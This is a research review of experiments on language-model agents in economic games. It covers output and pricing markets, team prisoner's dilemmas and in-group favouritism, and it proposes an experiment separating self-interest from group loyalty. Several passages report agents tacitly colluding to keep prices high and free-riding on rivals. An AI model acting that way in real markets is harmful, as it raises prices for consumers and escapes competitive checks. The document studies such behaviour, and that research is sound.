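The agents' later choices suggest that they were protecting their own future profits. When the experimenters raised one firm's output to 5.625, the other retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 after its rival cut output to 2.5. The restraint also faded near the end. One agent produced 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, its most profitable reply. An agent that valued its rival's profit as an end in itself would have had no reason to abandon restraint then. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled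 at the equilibrium.

Taking more in the last round isn't always selfish, though. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which players harvest a resource that regrows between rounds. Their combined earnings are highest if they all hold back until the final round and then take everything, because anything left over is worthless. An experimenter has to work out which choices in each round maximize combined earnings before interpreting a change at the end.

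Deshpande and Jacobson tested GPT-4, now a very old model, in markets where firms set both output and investment. Against programs that played the equilibrium or made the best reply to the previous round, it settled at the equilibrium in every run. Two GPT-4 firms facing each other produced as little as half the equilibrium output, and average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price. GPT-4 could therefore reach the equilibrium, but it didn't do so against a copy of itself.

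An average can hide differences between players. In the markets with five firms of different sizes, the four largest firms produced less than at equilibrium, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit by free-riding on the others' restraint. When programs that made the best reply replaced the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level.

What the agents see also affects how much they hold back from competing. Bichler and colleagues had pairs of agents sell identical products, with the cheaper seller getting all the customers. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full record, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that read summaries and chose a spread of prices every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

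To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the record had the largest effects. Prices stayed high when agents were asked for a spread of prices instead of a single one. Agents that saw the full record mentioned their rival's behaviour in 96% to 99% of their notes, compared with 3% to 6% for agents that saw summaries without the rival's prices. Each version had only five runs, and some results varied widely.

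Yao and colleagues found something similar in markets with more than two firms. Agents that saw only the total output behaved erratically and didn't learn to cooperate, even though a firm needs only the total to work out the price. An experimenter who compares loyalty in two versions of the extraction game should therefore show the groups the same record in both.

### A tournament between two teams

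*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) is the closest test of whether rivalry makes agents help their teammates. The title refers to a theory that, in people, repeated contact and competition between groups sustain cooperation better together than either does alone.

Six agents running on the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. There were three kinds of tournament:

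- With repeated play only, there were no teams, and everyone played everyone else.
- With team rivalry only, there were two teams of three, and agents played only against the other team.
- With both, there were two teams of three, and agents played teammates as well as rivals.

The prompts called the two choices "action_a" and "action_b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't sway the agents. Each model played each kind of tournament five times. The table shows how often agents cooperated:

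| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Tonini and Galke found that Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when both features were present, and that the increase came mainly from matches between teammates. They conclude that an external rival increases the pressure to cooperate within a team. Cogito didn't fit this pattern. It also did worse on questions about the rules and its opponents, so they suggest that it understood the game less well.

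The agents' stated goals explain the results for Qwen3 and Phi-4 more simply. The goal was the highest personal score in the first kind of tournament, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. In the prompt's version of the game, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Cooperating therefore raises a pair's total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. So an agent that wants a high group score should always cooperate with a teammate, whether or not there is a rival team.

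The mix of matches also changed, which could have raised the overall cooperation rate even if agents treated their rivals the same way. Under rivalry alone, there were no matches between teammates, but in the combined tournament they made up 6 of the 15 matches. If Phi-4 agents still cooperated with rivals 13% of the time and all matches were equally long, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would be enough to produce the overall rate of 43%. For Qwen3, the same calculation gives a cooperation rate with teammates of about 46%.

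Cooperation in the first round of a match also rose compared with repeated play alone, from 0.27 to 0.39 for Qwen3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Phi-4. Agents didn't know who their opponent was in that round, so the rise could reflect general goodwill. It could also reflect loyalty to the group, because two of an agent's five possible opponents in the combined tournament were teammates, which gave an agent with a group goal a reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent. The margins of error overlap, so the rise may also be due to chance.

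The paper's payoff table differs from its prompt. In the table, a lone cooperator loses 1 point and two defectors get 0 each. In the prompt, the lone cooperator gets 0 and the two defectors get 1 each. In both versions, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But moving from joint defection to joint cooperation gains each player 3 points in the table and only 2 in the prompt. The sample match record agrees with the prompt, so the agents probably played that version.

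An experimenter could isolate the effect of rivalry by giving two sets of teams the same group goal and the same matches between teammates, but telling only one set about a rival team. The results would still provide little evidence about how a group reaches a decision, because the teammates in this tournament never conferred or submitted a joint number.

### Why agents favour their group

The group score in the game gave agents a reason to help teammates. Chen removed that reason to study where favouritism comes from. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a teammate and an outsider. Each agent then made separate decisions in which it could also keep points. These decisions differed in one respect at a time, such as whether the agent could see its record of the ten rounds.

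The record of the ten rounds usually mattered more than the group label alone. It added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents extended this favouritism to newcomers with the same label as their teammates.

Chen then replaced the real records with scripted ones. The table shows how many more points agents gave a teammate than an outsider, with labels hidden so that they had to recognise each other by name:

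| What the record showed | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone split evenly | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's group favoured the other group | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Groups favoured themselves, but this teammate was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

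All fifteen OpenAI models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. Attachment to the group doesn't easily explain this, and Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen. In the last row, which shows the effect of individual reputation, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured a generous outsider over a stingy teammate, while the four smallest favoured the teammate. Showing the labels shifted some mid-sized models back towards favouring their group.

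An agent might continue any pattern it finds in its record. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that this depends on whose behaviour the record shows. Its favouritism was 5.0 points when the scripted record showed only what others had done, and 0.2 when it showed only the agent's own past choices. In real rounds, Astra agents split the points evenly from the start, so they had no favouritism to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

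Loyalty in the tenth round of a contest may therefore result from the record of the first nine. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring loyalty in the first round or by giving every group the same scripted record. The experimenter also needs to test several wordings of the prompt, because rewriting it in plain prose eliminated the effect of the record in GPT-4.1 mini.

How a group treats a wrongdoer also affects its members' attachment to it. In another scripted continuation, two teammates targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Agents on 12 of the 15 models then gave much less even to teammates who hadn't taken part, and mostly kept the points for themselves. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored attachment better than an apology or repayment of the points. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group was later 2.3 points if nobody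 did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. In a contest with a private chore, what members say about a shirker could therefore affect how much the others do for the group afterwards.

### What experiments on people suggest

The groups in Chen's experiment didn't make joint decisions. *Beyond the Group Mind*, a review that pooled 130 comparisons, found that groups of people compete harder than individuals, and that joint decisions widen this gap. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of the other side and greed for what it has. The gap was also wider when the conflict of interest was severe, and it was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent always cooperated or chose freely.

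This suggests testing groups against two kinds of program. Rivals that always name 20 never retaliate, so a group that names 40 against them does so for the gain. Rivals that copy the group's previous number give it a selfish reason to hold back. If it names *x* every round, it soon earns *x* × (120 − 3*x*) per round, which is largest when *x* is 20. A selfish group that plans ahead therefore chooses the same number as one that cares about everybody, at least until the last round. If a group names 40 against the first kind of rival and 20 against the second, it is holding back against the second for its own benefit.

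Whether the person who decides has to answer to the group may also matter. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders accountable to their group were more competitive than individuals. If one agent submits its group's number, the prompt should state whether its teammates will find out what it chose.

*“In-group love” and “out-group hate” as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced a game that helps to separate wanting one's own group to gain from wanting the other group to lose. Each member of two groups can keep money, give it to a pool that helps only their own group, or give it to a pool that helps their group and harms the other. When groups of three played the game repeatedly, having the pool that did not harm the other group significantly reduced conflict between them.

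The extraction game, like the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, can't separate the two motives, because a group can raise its earnings only by taking from the lake that all three share. An experimenter could add a pond that only one group can fish. When both rivals name 20, that group chooses between naming 40 and naming 20 while also using the pond. Naming 40 earns it 1,600 points. If the pond is worth 410, using it earns the group 1,610 and spares the rivals 800, so only a group that wants to harm them, or has misunderstood the rules, would name 40. If the pond is worth 300, a group that uses it gives up 100 points to spare its rivals 800. By varying the pond's value, the experimenter can measure how many points the group will give up to avoid harming its rivals.

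### What a stated goal changes

People bring their own motives to an experiment, but agents often get theirs from the prompt. The free-riding experiments of Huynh and colleagues and of Yadav and colleagues showed that a stated goal can strongly affect what agents do without determining it.

Willis and colleagues studied goals by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to take either a collective or a selfish attitude and write a strategy for a game. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program, so the researchers could run the same strategy in groups of up to 256. They used four words for each attitude to avoid depending on one loaded word, including "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective attitude and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for the selfish one.

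The same instructions had different effects depending on the model and the game. In all three games, Gemini's selfish and collective strategies were more alike than any other model's. For Claude and Gemini, the two strategies differed much less in the extraction game, where players share a resource, than in the other two games. A small difference there might therefore come from how a model interprets the goals in that kind of game, and wouldn't prove that the model has a fixed loyalty.

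Leaving the goal out also affects behavior. When Yao and colleagues didn't tell agents whether to plan for one round or many, the agents wavered between the two, and the results depended heavily on the model. But testing without a stated goal is the only way to see what a model does by default, so it is worth including, with extra runs.

Discussion could also change which goal agents pursue. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models alone and in discussing groups on moral dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others. All the models found such harm more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1's shift was clear only in groups of three. In a contest, this willingness to put total welfare first could make a group more considerate of its rivals, but it could equally make members more willing to harm rivals for the good of their own group. We can't tell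 from these dilemmas which would happen.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares the same agents alone and in groups that hold discussions while also varying whose interest the agents are supposed to serve. The extraction game allows this comparison, but when members share their group's earnings equally, selfish and loyal members both want the group to name 40, so this preference doesn't show which kind a member is.

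A private bonus separates the two. Suppose two rival groups have already submitted 20 each, and one member of the third group gets an extra 60 points if its group names 30. These are the points each choice would bring:

| Group number | Member with the bonus | Its group | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 30 | 560 | 1,560 | 3,560 |
| 40 | 533 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Of all possible numbers, 30 is best for the member, 40 for its group and 20 for everyone together. A member might also choose 30 because it is the textbook equilibrium, so some groups should play without the bonus. Choices are evidence of self-interest only if they are closer to 30 with the bonus than without it.

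The experimenter then gives the agents one of four goals:

- Individual: earn as many points for yourself as you can.
- Group: earn as many points for your group as you can.
- Collective: earn as many points for all three groups together as you can.
- Unstated: the prompt gives only the rules and the payoffs.

These wordings avoid the word "highest", used by Tonini and Galke, because it could make an agent try to beat the others instead of trying to earn more. The experimenter should use several versions of each wording and give all members of a group the same goal.

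Each goal needs three forms of decision. In the first, the member with the bonus chooses the number alone, and its two teammates only share the earnings. In the second, all three members privately name a number, and a random draw picks one. In the third, they exchange messages before naming their final numbers, and a random draw again picks one. The payoffs are the same in all three. Comparing the first two forms shows the effect of deciding alongside others, and comparing the last two shows the effect of talking.

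All groups play a single round against the same two numbers, which removes fear of retaliation and leaves no earlier behaviour to copy. An 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in the loyalty score between two conditions requires about 63 groups in each, if scores have a standard deviation of 1. Four goals and three forms of decision make 12 conditions, or 756 groups per model. Testing whether discussion has a larger effect under one goal than under another takes about twice as many groups.

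The most revealing results would come from agents that are not given a goal. If the member with the bonus names 30 when deciding alone and 40 after discussion, it has given up 27 points for its group, and its teammates' messages would show whether they asked it to. If it names 20 alone and 40 after discussion, the discussion has made it favour its group over everyone else. If agents name 30, 40 and 20 under the three stated goals whether or not they talk, they are following instructions well, and their choices are not evidence of loyalty.

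One more control would test whether a group that names 20 cares about its rivals. The experimenter tells some groups that their rivals' points count and others that they will be thrown away. When no goal is stated, a group that cares about its rivals should name 20 if their points count and 40 if they don't. A group that names 20 in both cases has some other reason, such as copying the number its rivals chose.
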